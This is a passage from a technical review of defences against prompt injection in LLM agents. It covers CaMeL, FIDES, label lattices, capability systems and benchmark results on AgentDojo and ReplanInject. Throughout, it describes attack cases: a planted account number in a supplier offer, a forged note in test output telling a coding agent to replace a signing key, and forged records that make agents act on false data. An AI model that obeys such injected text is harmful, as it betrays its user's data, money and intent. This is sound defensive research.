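That lasts only while nothing turns a handle back into text that a planner reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how this can happen between agents, even when each one runs CaMeL. One agent includes a value it got from a tool in a request to another agent, and the second agent's planner then receives that value as part of its instructions.

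A planner that works step by step can react to some events, such as trying something else when the monitor refuses a call. But a handle conveys almost nothing about the data. Costa and colleagues point out that a planner that sees only handles, and can't query what they stand for, can solve only tasks in which the same calls work whatever the data contain. Their system, FIDES, therefore uses labels to decide which values to hide and shows the planner the rest.

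Handles are also awkward to use. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reprints the instructions that FIDES gives its planner, which must query the quarantined model separately for each argument, copy names exactly and never access a variable's fields. Even with such instructions, Costa and colleagues saw GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, mix up the names in several tasks.

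Calling the planner repeatedly is expensive. Foerster and colleagues measured the extra tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) that each design used when operating a computer screen. CaMeL's design had an overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's token use. The design based on FIDES had an overhead of 29.6 times, because it sent the planner the full history again at every step. Costa and colleagues say they had not optimised FIDES for efficiency and suggest grouping several questions into one, so part of this gap may be avoidable.

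### Six patterns and what they allow

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, including the dual-model pattern and CaMeL's approach. They are based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects.

| Pattern | What it forbids | A task it still allows |
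|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model can't see the results of its actions or act outside a fixed list | Sending a customer to the page for changing a password |
| Plan then execute | Tool results can't change the list of actions that the model chose in advance | Emailing today's schedule to the user's boss |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads an untrusted file can't use tools or pass free text to a model that can | Finding this month's invoices and emailing them to the accountants |
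| Dual model | The planner can't read untrusted text, and the model that reads it can't use tools | Finding an address in a document and sending an email to it |
| Code then execute | Data can't alter the program that the planner has written | Comparing hotels and booking the one that best fits the user's criteria |
| Context minimisation | The user's prompt can't shape the final answer, because the program removes it first | Showing a customer the current car offers without being talked into a discount |

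Plan-then-execute is looser than the dual-model pattern because the model may read tool results as long as its list of actions stays fixed. In the schedule example, the user gives the boss's name and the plan already contains the address. An injection in the calendar can change the email's body but not its recipient. An injection couldn't have redirected Bob's document either if the user had typed Bob's address.

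In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself sent to the accountants, but it can't affect how the system treats the other files. The same approach works for screening job applicants, where a dishonest applicant can inflate their own score but can't lower a rival's.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications, including an assistant that sorts files on a computer. If the assistant can choose only from ready-made commands, injections in the files can't affect it, but it loses most of its ability to search by meaning. If it commits in advance to the commands for finding and moving files, an injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. If a separate model assigns each file to a category, the assistant keeps more of its usefulness and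 an injection affects only the file that contains it, but this works only for jobs that can be split by file.

How much an assistant loses from this separation depends on what it is used for. An email and calendar assistant loses little, since what a stranger writes should rarely determine which actions it takes. Its plans do need some flexibility. To tell the user's regular collaborators about a holiday, for instance, it has to email people whose names and number it doesn't know when it makes the plan. A database assistant loses more, because it can no longer look at the results of a query and decide whether they answer the question.

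In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a coding agent loses a lot of information about outside code. It sees only a formal list of functions, without explanations or examples, and a function's name might be limited to 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to get through. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, is less sure, because even a name that short can spell out a harmful command. Both views are informed guesses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also judge usefulness by reasoning about designs rather than by counting completed tasks.

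### Whether general-purpose agents can offer guarantees

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept these restrictions because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while agents and their defences rely on current kinds of language model. The agents they have in mind take on arbitrary tasks, handle untrusted data along the way, and have powerful tools, such as running code.

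The poor record of defences that depend on a model's good behaviour supports separating the model that plans from the model that reads. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one. These included spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it. Dongol also proves that marking can't provide a guarantee by itself. For any marking scheme that keeps different texts distinguishable, some possible model reacts to the marked text exactly as another model reacts to the original. Real models may behave much better than this worst case, but their safety then depends on an assumption about the model that the proof can't establish.

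*Confused ChatGPT* (2026), a study of apps that exchange data through ChatGPT, gives a reason to expect the problem to persist. The apps return ordinary language, and no fixed format can separate a harmless list of hotels from an instruction worded as a hotel result, so only another fallible model could tell them apart. This is a strong argument against letting a planner read the text, but a weaker one against handles, which let the planner pass on a hotel description without reading it.

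CaMeL is a possible counterexample, depending on what "general-purpose" means. The same planner and interpreter can handle email, banking and travel, and the guarantee of control-flow integrity covers all three. Foerster and colleagues extended the design to computer screens, where agents had seemed to need constant feedback. But in each run CaMeL can do only what the planner wrote down before reading anything. It can't handle requests like completing the tasks due today in a to-do app, an example Costa and colleagues discuss, because the actions depend on what is in the list.

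A guarantee can also be reliable but meaningless, as when a monitor permits any shell command. Control-flow integrity rules out much more, but Bob's document can still go to a stranger.

Dongol's method doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, since they have no fixed plan to compare against. This limit of one method doesn't prove that such agents can never have guarantees. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make. If an agent reads untrusted text and may then take any action, its safety depends on how a model responds to that text, and nobody can yet prove how the model will respond. An agent that commits to its actions before reading the text can have a guarantee, even if it serves many applications. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend building agents for specific applications, but their code-then-execute pattern doesn't require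 that.

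## Labels and capabilities that decide where data may go

To keep Bob's document from going to a planted address, a reference monitor needs a record of where that address came from. Computer security has two old techniques for this. Labels describe data, and code updates them as the data moves. Capabilities permit particular uses of particular things, and code checks them before each use.

### How labels combine

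The simplest scheme gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have written the data. The confidentiality label is "public" or "secret". In an example from Costa and colleagues, a search of a company database returns trusted, secret data, while a web search returns untrusted, public data.

An agent might write a report using text from the web and data from a secret database. The report is untrusted because it draws on the web text, and secret because it may repeat something from the database. When data is combined, the result always takes the more restrictive label for trust and the more restrictive label for secrecy.

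Where different people may see different things, a label can list who may read the data and who could have written it. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara may read a budget, while Ben, Cara and Dev may read a list of salaries, and an agent summarises the two together:

| Document | May read it | Could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Ana, Ben, Cara | Ana, Ben |
| Salaries | Ben, Cara, Dev | Dev |
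| Summary of both | Ben, Cara | Ana, Ben, Dev |

Only people on both lists of readers may see the summary. Ana may not read it because it could reveal a salary, and Dev may not because it could reveal the budget. The summary's list of writers includes everyone on either list of writers, since any of them could have influenced it.

Labels that combine in this way form a lattice, which has an order and a join. The order is written ⊑, and ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁. The join, written ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The join of two sets of readers is their intersection, and the join of two sets of writers is their union. Some labels aren't comparable. For example, "trusted and secret" is neither above nor below "untrusted and public", but their join, "untrusted and secret", is above both.

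In Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, code around each tool labels data as the tool reads it. An email's label, for example, lists its sender and recipients as the permitted readers, although one of them may have shared it more widely. A model's output is harder to label because nobody can reliably trace a sentence back to the parts of the prompt that influenced it, so FIDES gives the output the join of the labels of everything the model read.

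### Two policies and one email task

With labels in place, the monitor can decide about a call without interpreting any text. Costa and colleagues set out two basic policies:

- A consequential action, such as sending a message or moving money, must be trusted. Nothing untrusted may have influenced the choice of tool or its arguments.
- A call may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. If R is the set of people in a group chat and S is the set of people who may read the data, R must be a subset of S.

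Under the second policy, which protects confidentiality, an attacker could still use prompt injection to make the agent send a message, but only to people who may read what it contains. The policy for consequential actions keeps the attacker from triggering the call that sends the message, but it lets the user reveal a secret on purpose. A monitor that applies both policies gives the strongest protection but also blocks the most calls.

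Suppose the user asks FIDES to summarise the latest three emails and send the summary to Dana on Slack. The planner makes three calls:

| The planner's call | What FIDES stores | What the planner sees |
|---|---|---|
| `read_emails(number=3)` | The text of the emails, untrusted | The name `#read_emails_0` |
| `query_llm("Summarise these", #read_emails_0)` | The summary, also untrusted | The name `#query_llm_0` |
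| `send_message(to=Dana, message=#query_llm_0)` | Nothing | Confirmation that the message went out |

FIDES compares the label of a tool's result with the conversation's label before adding the result to the conversation. The text of the emails has a more restrictive label, so FIDES hides the text in a variable. The planner can still see any field that wouldn't raise the conversation's label, such as a timestamp set by the mail server. The conversation therefore stays trusted, as do the planner's decision to send a message and its choice of Dana as the recipient, and only the message itself is untrusted.

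The planner can also reveal a variable with a tool called `inspect`. If it had opened the emails and written the summary itself, the conversation would have become untrusted, and the policy for consequential actions would have blocked the message to Dana.

Even the third call in the table breaks that policy if the monitor applies it literally, because one of the arguments is untrusted. A more practical policy would require a trusted choice of tool and a trusted recipient, but accept an untrusted message. The version that Costa and colleagues tested was looser still, because it ignored the labels of arguments. It would have let Bob's document go to the attacker, because the planner's decision to send an email was trusted and the monitor wouldn't have checked where the address came from.

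Dana also might not be allowed to read the emails. For messages, the tested rules accept a call that satisfies either policy, so the user's request is enough to allow sharing the summary with her.

### Why labels only rise

Each time a message enters the conversation, FIDES replaces the conversation's label with the join of that label and the message's. A join is at least as restrictive as each label that went into it, so the conversation's label can never become less restrictive. This precaution is reasonable because once the model has read a stranger's text, that text stays in every later prompt and could influence any later choice.

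But the label doesn't show which choices the text influenced, so an agent that reads one public web page at the start can't make an unrelated payment an hour later. Costa and colleagues measured how much this limits an ordinary agent by adding labels and policy checks but no variables. With GPT-4o, the agent's utility fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in AgentDojo's banking setting and from 93.3% to 20% in its Slack setting.

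Variables avoid much of this if the planner doesn't open them unnecessarily. In one Slack task, GPT-4o requested a list of channels although the user had already named the one it needed, which made the conversation untrusted for no benefit.

Lowering a label requires an exception that somebody has authorised in advance. A company might let code mark a document as trusted if a detector finds no injection in it. Costa and colleagues warn that such exceptions can weaken the guarantee, because it then depends on a detector that sometimes fails. Other exceptions allow only short answers from untrusted text, or require the user to approve the action.

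### What the choice of action reveals

Labels follow data as it moves, but the decision to act can also carry information, which is called an implicit flow. Suppose a user asks an agent to book an appointment at a cancer clinic if a test result is positive. Anyone who sees the booking can infer the result, even if the booking doesn't contain it.

The strongest standard, noninterference, rules out implicit flows. It requires the same public outcome from any two starting states that differ only in their secrets. Costa and colleagues point out that, for an agent, this would essentially mean that no tool may write anything public after any tool has read something secret. They consider this too restrictive and settle for a weaker property called explicit secrecy.

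To define it, let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the tools' data that agree on everything public, written d₁ =ₗ d₂. Run the agent on d₁, and let g be the combined effect of the calls it makes. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂),

which means that the same calls, applied to the other state, leave the same public data. The definition holds g fixed, so it ignores the possibility that the agent would have made different calls if it had started from d₂. In the clinic example, the booking call writes the same appointment whichever result is in the file, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy even though the booking gives the result away.

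TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, has the same limit. Explicit secrecy prevents an agent from copying a secret file into a public message, which is how an attacker would steal most data. Someone who watches many calls could still learn a few facts at a time.

Integrity labels have a similar gap. In one of Costa and colleagues' test tasks, the user wants Alice added to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The variables hide the channel names and message text from the planner, but it can still count the messages and pick the right channel. Anyone who can post messages can therefore influence which channel Alice joins, even though the conversation is still labeled trusted.

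### What FIDES achieved in its own tests

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o and with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and averaged five runs. These are the results for o1 without attacks, as percentages of tasks completed. The means weight the four settings equally:

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
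| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| FIDES, policy checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise a comparison between two agents that both have policy checks, in which FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner. Compared with an unprotected agent, FIDES completed about 23 points fewer. Roughly 6 of those points were lost because working with variables is awkward, and the other 17 because of the policy checks.

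The model's skill made a large difference. With GPT-4o, working with variables lowered the score by almost 24 points before any policy applied, and FIDES with checks completed only 50% of tasks. A better model can reduce that loss, but not the refusals the policy is designed to produce. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, so the right actions depend on the data.

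In the attack tests with GPT-4o, the ordinary agent carried out 152 injections. FIDES without policy checks carried out 21, because the planner could open untrusted variables and then act without restriction. With policy checks, no agent carried out any. AgentDojo's scoring still reported three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues rejected all three after examining them. The scorer had, for example, counted a call that the monitor blocked.

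The count of zero successful attacks depends on favourable labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels covered every route the tested attacks could take. A company would have to work out for itself which fields strangers can write to. The count also excludes attacks that only change what the agent tells the user, such as one that makes it recommend a particular hotel.

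### Capabilities and the confused deputy

Labels restrict an agent according to what it has read, while capabilities restrict it according to the permissions it holds. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, subtitled "or why capabilities might have been invented", describes the problem that arises when one party names a thing and another supplies the authority to act on it. For example, a stranger's email can supply an account number while the user's credentials supply the power to pay. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes the underlying condition as ambient authority, where naming a resource is enough to act on it. A capability removes this condition by tying permission to a particular resource and use, so an agent without one for that account can still name it but can't pay it.

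Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three common software packages for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent could use, but by default none had a deterministic check on whether a call was permitted with the values the model had chosen. They checked only the form of the arguments, so an attacker's account number would pass.

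To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic used a simulated payment system and gave LangChain a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain ran it. The same call failed when it first had to pass through ScopeGate, a monitor that compares the account with a list the operator has verified. ScopeGate also limits amounts and denies any tool the policy doesn't mention. In tests, it allowed none of 48 prepared attempts to evade it. Deterministic code can still be wrong, though. An earlier version of ScopeGate allowed a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number" because its comparison with the limit didn't catch that value.

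A list of verified accounts suits a merchant with one payout account, but an assistant often has to write to people nobody listed in advance. CaMeL instead tags values with where they came from and who may read them. It calls these tags capabilities, though they resemble labels. In an example from Willison, the quarantined model finds Bob's address in an email. The interpreter tags the address as derived from that email, and a policy allows `send_email` only if the recipient is trusted. If the user doesn't already trust the address, the system can ask for approval.

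This protects Bob's document, but it also interrupts the errand when the notes are genuine. The user said the address was in the notes, and the tags are the same whether the notes are genuine or forged. Willison worries that people who must approve many such requests will start to approve everything, and that few users could write good policies. He has worked on application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's cloud permission system difficult.

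### Checking where each argument came from

Several systems from 2026 combine permissions with a record of where each argument came from. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which the model must request a signed token before every call. The token names the agent, the action and the resource, and it expires quickly. A token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The policy engine issues it only if the recipient has some support in trusted context, such as the user's request. It issues no token for a recipient that appears only in untrusted text, so AgentCap would refuse both versions of Bob's errand.

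AgentCap reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 33.2% to zero with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Utility without attacks fell by 7.2 percentage points, and utility under attack barely changed. With GPT-4o, 5.1% of attacks still succeeded, some through arguments the policy didn't protect or fields it didn't label.

AgentCap reduces usefulness much less than FIDES did in Costa and colleagues' measurements, but the comparison isn't fair to either system. AgentCap lets the planner read untrusted text without treating all its later actions as untrusted, and protects only the arguments named in its policies. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote those policies from the benchmark's own tools and task descriptions, although they fixed the policies before the tests.

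Another approach specifies which kind of source may supply each part of a call. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open one issue in a named GitHub repository. The PDFs may supply the contents of the tables and perhaps the text of the issue, but only the user may supply the repository's name. This prevents hidden text from sending the issue to an attacker's repository. It also prevents the planner from accidentally using a table heading as the repository's name.

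Zheng and colleagues' prototype replayed recorded events from four benchmarks and accepted none of the 3,746 unsafe ones. When they merged all the sources into one trusted category, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have denied. Most of the protection therefore comes from keeping sources separate. The replay didn't measure how many tasks a live agent would finish.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) extends the idea to whether to make a call at all. An agent may use the log from a failed test to identify the file that needs fixing, but not to choose the tool, mark a change as approved or trigger a retry. Santos-Grueiro uses the term "authority laundering" for cases where text that should serve only as evidence gains the power to cause an action. In 400 coding runs, the system finished 231 tasks safely and let no unauthorised action through.

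### Permissions for coding agents that narrow and expire

Coding agents raise a different problem, because the dangerous action is often one the task requires. An agent has to edit source files to repair a program, and an attacker can use an injection to request one more edit. In an example from Bouras and colleagues, the output of a test contains a note, apparently from the project's automated systems, with an instruction to replace a signing key. The agent would make this change in an ordinary source file, which a list of forbidden files wouldn't include.

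Their system, CapScope, divides permissions among several agents. Before any agent reads the project's files, a model is given only the user's request and the file names, and predicts which permissions the task will need. Code checks this prediction and fixes it as the upper limit on permissions for the task. One agent runs the tests without permission to edit source files, and a second agent has that permission so it can make the repair. If the first agent reads the false note and tries to replace the key, the monitor blocks the change.

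Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small repairs in Python, with 75 runs for each arrangement:

| Permissions | Injected action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

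CapScope completed as many repairs as the shared policy while carrying out far fewer injected actions. Dividing the permissions made the work take longer, partly because some agents kept repeating a refused request. Of CapScope's seven failures, only two happened because the predicted permissions were too narrow. In three others, the repair was finished but the run had exceeded its time limit. The sample is small, though, and the tasks don't include the long or unpredictable changes where predicting permissions would be hardest.

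CapScope doesn't guarantee confidentiality, because an agent that may read one file and write to another can copy data between them. Only a label on the data could catch this. Permission to run tests also lets the agent run whatever code the tests load, so Bouras and colleagues still recommend a sandbox.

A permission can also outlast its purpose. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes an agent that adds a timeout setting to one file and needs a second file for part of the job. His monitor, PORTICO, handles this in steps:

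1. At the start, the agent can use the first file and its tests.
2. It asks for the second file. The task's written contract allows this request, so PORTICO issues temporary handles for reading and editing the file.
3. The agent uses the handles to make its change.
4. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles. The agent can't trigger or prevent this by claiming that the tests passed or failed, because the monitor runs them itself.
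5. If the agent tries a cancelled handle, PORTICO refuses.

In a comparison where only the cancellation of permissions differed, both versions completed all 10 tasks. The version without cancellation then let the agent reread the file in all 10 cases, while PORTICO refused every time. This confirms that the mechanism works, but the comparison did not measure how often agents misuse old permissions in practice.

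On a larger set of coding tasks, PORTICO finished 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools. When Santos-Grueiro removed the option to request more permissions, success fell to 21%. An agent with fixed minimal permissions was safe but could do little, and most of PORTICO's usefulness came from letting the agent request more permissions as the work required.

### False data without a false instruction

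Most of these defences aim to stop an agent from obeying a stranger. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, argue that an attacker often doesn't need the agent to obey. The attacker's text can imitate the format of the data around it, so that the model mistakes part of one email for a second email from a colleague, or a stranger's comment for one from a project's maintainer. The agent then does what the user asked, but with false information. Ordinary software would treat the forged record as part of the field that contains it, but a language model may accept even a rough imitation of the format as real.

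Choi and colleagues also showed that human approval is weak protection here. Several coding agents asked the user before running a command, but they justified the command with the forged information, so it looked reasonable.

To compare defences, Choi and colleagues added 108 false-data attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Against an agent with no added defence, these attacks succeeded in 49.1% of cases, while the benchmark's existing attacks, which inject instructions, succeeded in 0.2%.

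| Defence | What it does | Successful false-data attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | A model screens incoming text for injections | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent plans before it reads the data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Code adds unpredictable characters to the names of fields | 28.7% |
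| CaMeL without policies | Separates the planner from the quarantined model | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Adds tags and policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | Code checks each call's arguments against a policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks implicit flows | 0% |

The guard models had little to detect, because the text contained no suspicious instruction and the agent's actions matched the request. Separating the planner from the data helped more, but the quarantined model still extracted false values and the planner's program used them. The attack on Bob's address worked the same way, except that it used an instruction instead of a forged record.

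CaMeL's tags should have caught those values, but the normal version did hardly better than the one without policies. Choi and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the code, which they reported to CaMeL's developers. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result, the code dropped the tag that marked the value as untrusted, so the policies treated it as safe. Any label system can keep its guarantee only if the code carries the label through every step, and here the code failed at the step where an attacker has the most influence.

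The strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Progent and the random field names kept utility above 80% but let more than a fifth of the attacks through. Correct labels account for only part of strict CaMeL's 50-point loss, which also comes from planning without seeing the data and from tracking implicit flows. Choi and colleagues had also extended the policies to cover what the agent tells the user. They didn't test the normal version with the flaw repaired, which might stop most of the attacks with a smaller loss of utility.

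The 0.2% rate for injected instructions doesn't show that newer models have solved that problem. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao recorded a rate of 33.2% on the same benchmark for the later GPT-5.4, though they used a different set-up and turned the model's reasoning off.

Labels also record only who could have written a value, not whether it is correct. Even a trusted colleague can mistype an account number. If the user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number has to come from that file. If outsiders can write to the file, a policy strict enough to reject a forged number will also reject the real one.

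## Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

An agent asked to pay the bill in a file makes the same two calls whatever the file contains, one to read it and one to send the money. Only the account number and the amount come from the file. For other requests, the agent can't know which calls to make, or whether to make any, until it has read something. These tasks are the hardest for systems that keep outside text away from the planner, so the same system can look useful or nearly useless depending on how many of them a test includes.

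### What makes a task data-dependent

Costa and colleagues define a task as a triple (q, T, D), where q is the user's request, T is the list of available tools, and D is the set of possible states of the data when the agent starts. For a request about email, each d in D is one possible mailbox. The task also determines, for each d, the set S(d) of action sequences that would fulfil the request. Each sequence consists of tool calls followed by a final answer, regardless of how often the agent queries its model in between.

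A task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for every possible state of the data. In symbols, with the intersection taken over all d in D:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅

A task is data-independent if someone could write one list of calls in advance that would be right whatever the mailbox contains. Otherwise, it is data-dependent. Costa and colleagues treat forwarding an email as data-independent, even though the text sent differs from one mailbox to another. That makes sense only if a handle counts as the same argument regardless of what it stands for.

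A planner *realizes* a task with a given model if, for every d in D, the sequence of actions that the agent produces from d belongs to S(d). The agent therefore has to get the task right for every mailbox the user might have. Costa and colleagues sometimes ask only whether there is any model with which the planner would succeed, which separates the limits of a design from the mistakes of today's models.

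Under the two definitions, a planner that sees only handles is limited to data-independent tasks. If its model always gives the same output for the same input, the conversation is the same for every mailbox, so the agent always makes the same calls. That one sequence would have to belong to S(d) for every d.

### Where a fixed plan stops working

The Slack tasks described earlier, forwarding the latest three emails or sending a summary of them, are data-independent. The summary needs an extra call to the quarantined model, but the emails' contents don't affect the choice of calls.

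In the next example from Costa and colleagues, the user asks the agent to read the latest three emails and, if one of them requests a meeting, create the calendar event. The agent should create the event if an email proposes a meeting with Alice and Charlie on Friday at 3 p.m., but stop after reading if no email proposes one, so no single sequence of actions is right for both mailboxes.

A fixed list of calls therefore fails here, but a fixed program may still work. Without reading any email, CaMeL's planner can write a program that uses the quarantined model to check for a meeting request and creates the event only if the model finds one. The monitor may still block the call, because a stranger's email has influenced the condition.

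The to-do app is harder. When a user asks the agent to complete the tasks due today, the list might include sending a birthday message, cancelling a subscription or booking a dentist appointment. A program written beforehand would need a branch for every item that could appear, with the right tools and arguments in each. The planner can prepare for a few kinds of item it expects, but if the list is open-ended, it has to learn something about the items before it can choose the next call. No plan fixed in advance will work for such a list, whether the planner writes it as a list of calls or as a program.

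### How much a request leaves to the content

*Trident* (2026) introduces a defence of the same name and a benchmark called ReplanInject, and grades requests by how much of the plan they leave to outside content:

| Dependence | Example request | What the request leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Email Jane that I'll be 15 minutes late | Nothing |
| Partial | Finish the pending jobs in Jane's email about this weekend's buffet | Which jobs there are, and so which actions to take |
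| Full | Do what Jane's email says | Everything except where to look |

Because the request is about the buffet, a policy could allow messages and orders connected with the catering and refuse to change the user's password. It would not stop an attacker who writes about catering. Nobody can determine the narrowest sufficient permissions before the email is read, because the email contains the tasks that need them.

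With the last request, even this partial protection disappears. Suppose Jane's email contains her instruction to book a room, along with a forwarded passage in which an attacker tells the agent to send out a contract. A monitor can't tell which call Jane wants by comparing each one with the user's request, which mentions neither, or with the email, which includes both. If both instructions arrived in one message body, they also have the same label. On another day, Jane might send the identical email wanting the contract sent, with the booking added by an attacker, so any rule that gives the right verdict in the first case gives the wrong one in the second.

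The monitor could refuse to send any contracts, but then it would also block the ones Jane really asked for. *Trident* therefore sets a lower standard for such requests, which is that a defence should at least prevent attacks.

The user's request normally determines whether a sentence in a document is information or an order. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent asked to summarize the document should treat the sentence as information, but an agent told to do whatever the document asks should follow it. A detector that examines only the sentence can't distinguish the two cases. When the user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, every sentence in the email is a possible command, so comparing the sentences with the request no longer helps.

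### Why AgentDojo reveals little about these tasks

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by hand, with this result:

| Setting | Handles are enough | Also needs a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 19 | 19 | 2 |
| Travel | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Slack | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 26 | 51 | 20 |

Only 20 tasks are data-dependent, 16 of them in banking and Slack. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 that need planning during the run. The counts may differ because of tasks like the meeting request, where the right calls depend on the data but a planner can foresee the alternatives. On either count, a system can do well on AgentDojo without changing its plan.

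An agent can also pass some of these tasks without realizing them, because the definition requires success on every possible state of the data and a benchmark usually tests only one. Costa and colleagues ran a planner that could pass handles along but could not read their contents. Such a planner should be unable to complete any of the travel tasks, yet it completed 43% of them with GPT-4o and 2% with o1. With GPT-4o, it sometimes picked the highly rated hotel from a list without seeing any ratings.

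Banking had similar cases. One task asks for the price of a New Year's gift. The planner couldn't see the description, but it chose the only transaction dated 1 January. Another task asks the agent to pay a bill as it did last month. The planner couldn't find the details and did nothing, which the scoring function counted as correct. A few points of utility on AgentDojo may therefore reflect luck or inaction, especially for planners that see very little.

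### What CaMeL and FIDES complete when the content decides

ReplanInject has 45 tasks: 21 in banking, 14 in workspace, 6 in Slack and 4 in travel. It reuses AgentDojo's tools but has new data about a fictional organisation, so that models can't have memorised it. Two tasks don't depend on outside content and serve as controls, three depend on it fully, and the other 40 depend on it partly. In 22 of those 40, the request specifies the action and the content determines a condition or a choice, such as whether a venue is confirmed. In the other 18, the content determines which actions to take and how many.

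Every task has two attacker goals, and the injection sits inside text that the agent has to read, so a system can't score well by ignoring that text. Each goal is tried with four styles of injection, which makes 360 attacked runs, plus 45 clean ones. *Trident* repeated the whole set three times.

In one task, the user wants to buy equipment from one of two suppliers. The agent must read both offers, choose the cheapest option that can arrive by a given date, and pay the supplier's usual account. An attacker has added a note to one offer with a different account number. Without a defence, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 paid the attacker in all three runs. Neither CaMeL nor FIDES completed the purchase in any of their three runs.

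*Trident* compares the systems on both benchmarks. In these runs, neither CaMeL nor FIDES could ask a user to approve a blocked call. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

| System and model | AgentDojo, no attack | AgentDojo, under attack | ReplanInject, no attack | ReplanInject, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, GPT-4.1 | 82.5 | 56.9 | about 86 | 20.2 |
| No defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 88.9 | 58.9 |
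| CaMeL, GPT-4.1 | 42.3 | 46.4 | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| CaMeL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.4 | 50.8 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| FIDES, GPT-4.1 | 25.8 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| FIDES, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.1 | 39.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

CaMeL completed a little over half as many tasks as the undefended agent on AgentDojo, but only about a tenth as many on ReplanInject, where FIDES completed even fewer. The two benchmarks share their tools, and *Trident* kept the models and CaMeL's policies the same, so most of the drop must come from the tasks. Results on AgentDojo's own 20 data-dependent tasks support this, since CaMeL and FIDES completed between 13.7% and 21.9% of them under attack.

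The undefended agent also did badly on ReplanInject when attacked. With GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded in 68.1% of runs, compared with 34.1% on AgentDojo. Even with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, 12.9% succeeded on ReplanInject. No attack succeeded against CaMeL on either benchmark, and the highest success rate against FIDES was 0.1%.

These tasks are a severe test by design. The researchers chose tasks of a kind their own system can handle, and nearly all of them leave part of the plan to untrusted content. CaMeL's 7% score on ReplanInject is therefore not an estimate of the share of an ordinary user's requests it would complete.

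### Why CaMeL's runs failed

*Trident* attributes CaMeL's low score to a program written before the planner has read the content. The breakdown of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1 suggests a more complicated explanation:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 116 | 9.5% |
| The policy denied a legitimate call | 574 | 47.2% |
| The quarantined model failed to extract a value | 377 | 31.0% |
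| No cause given | 148 | 12.2% |

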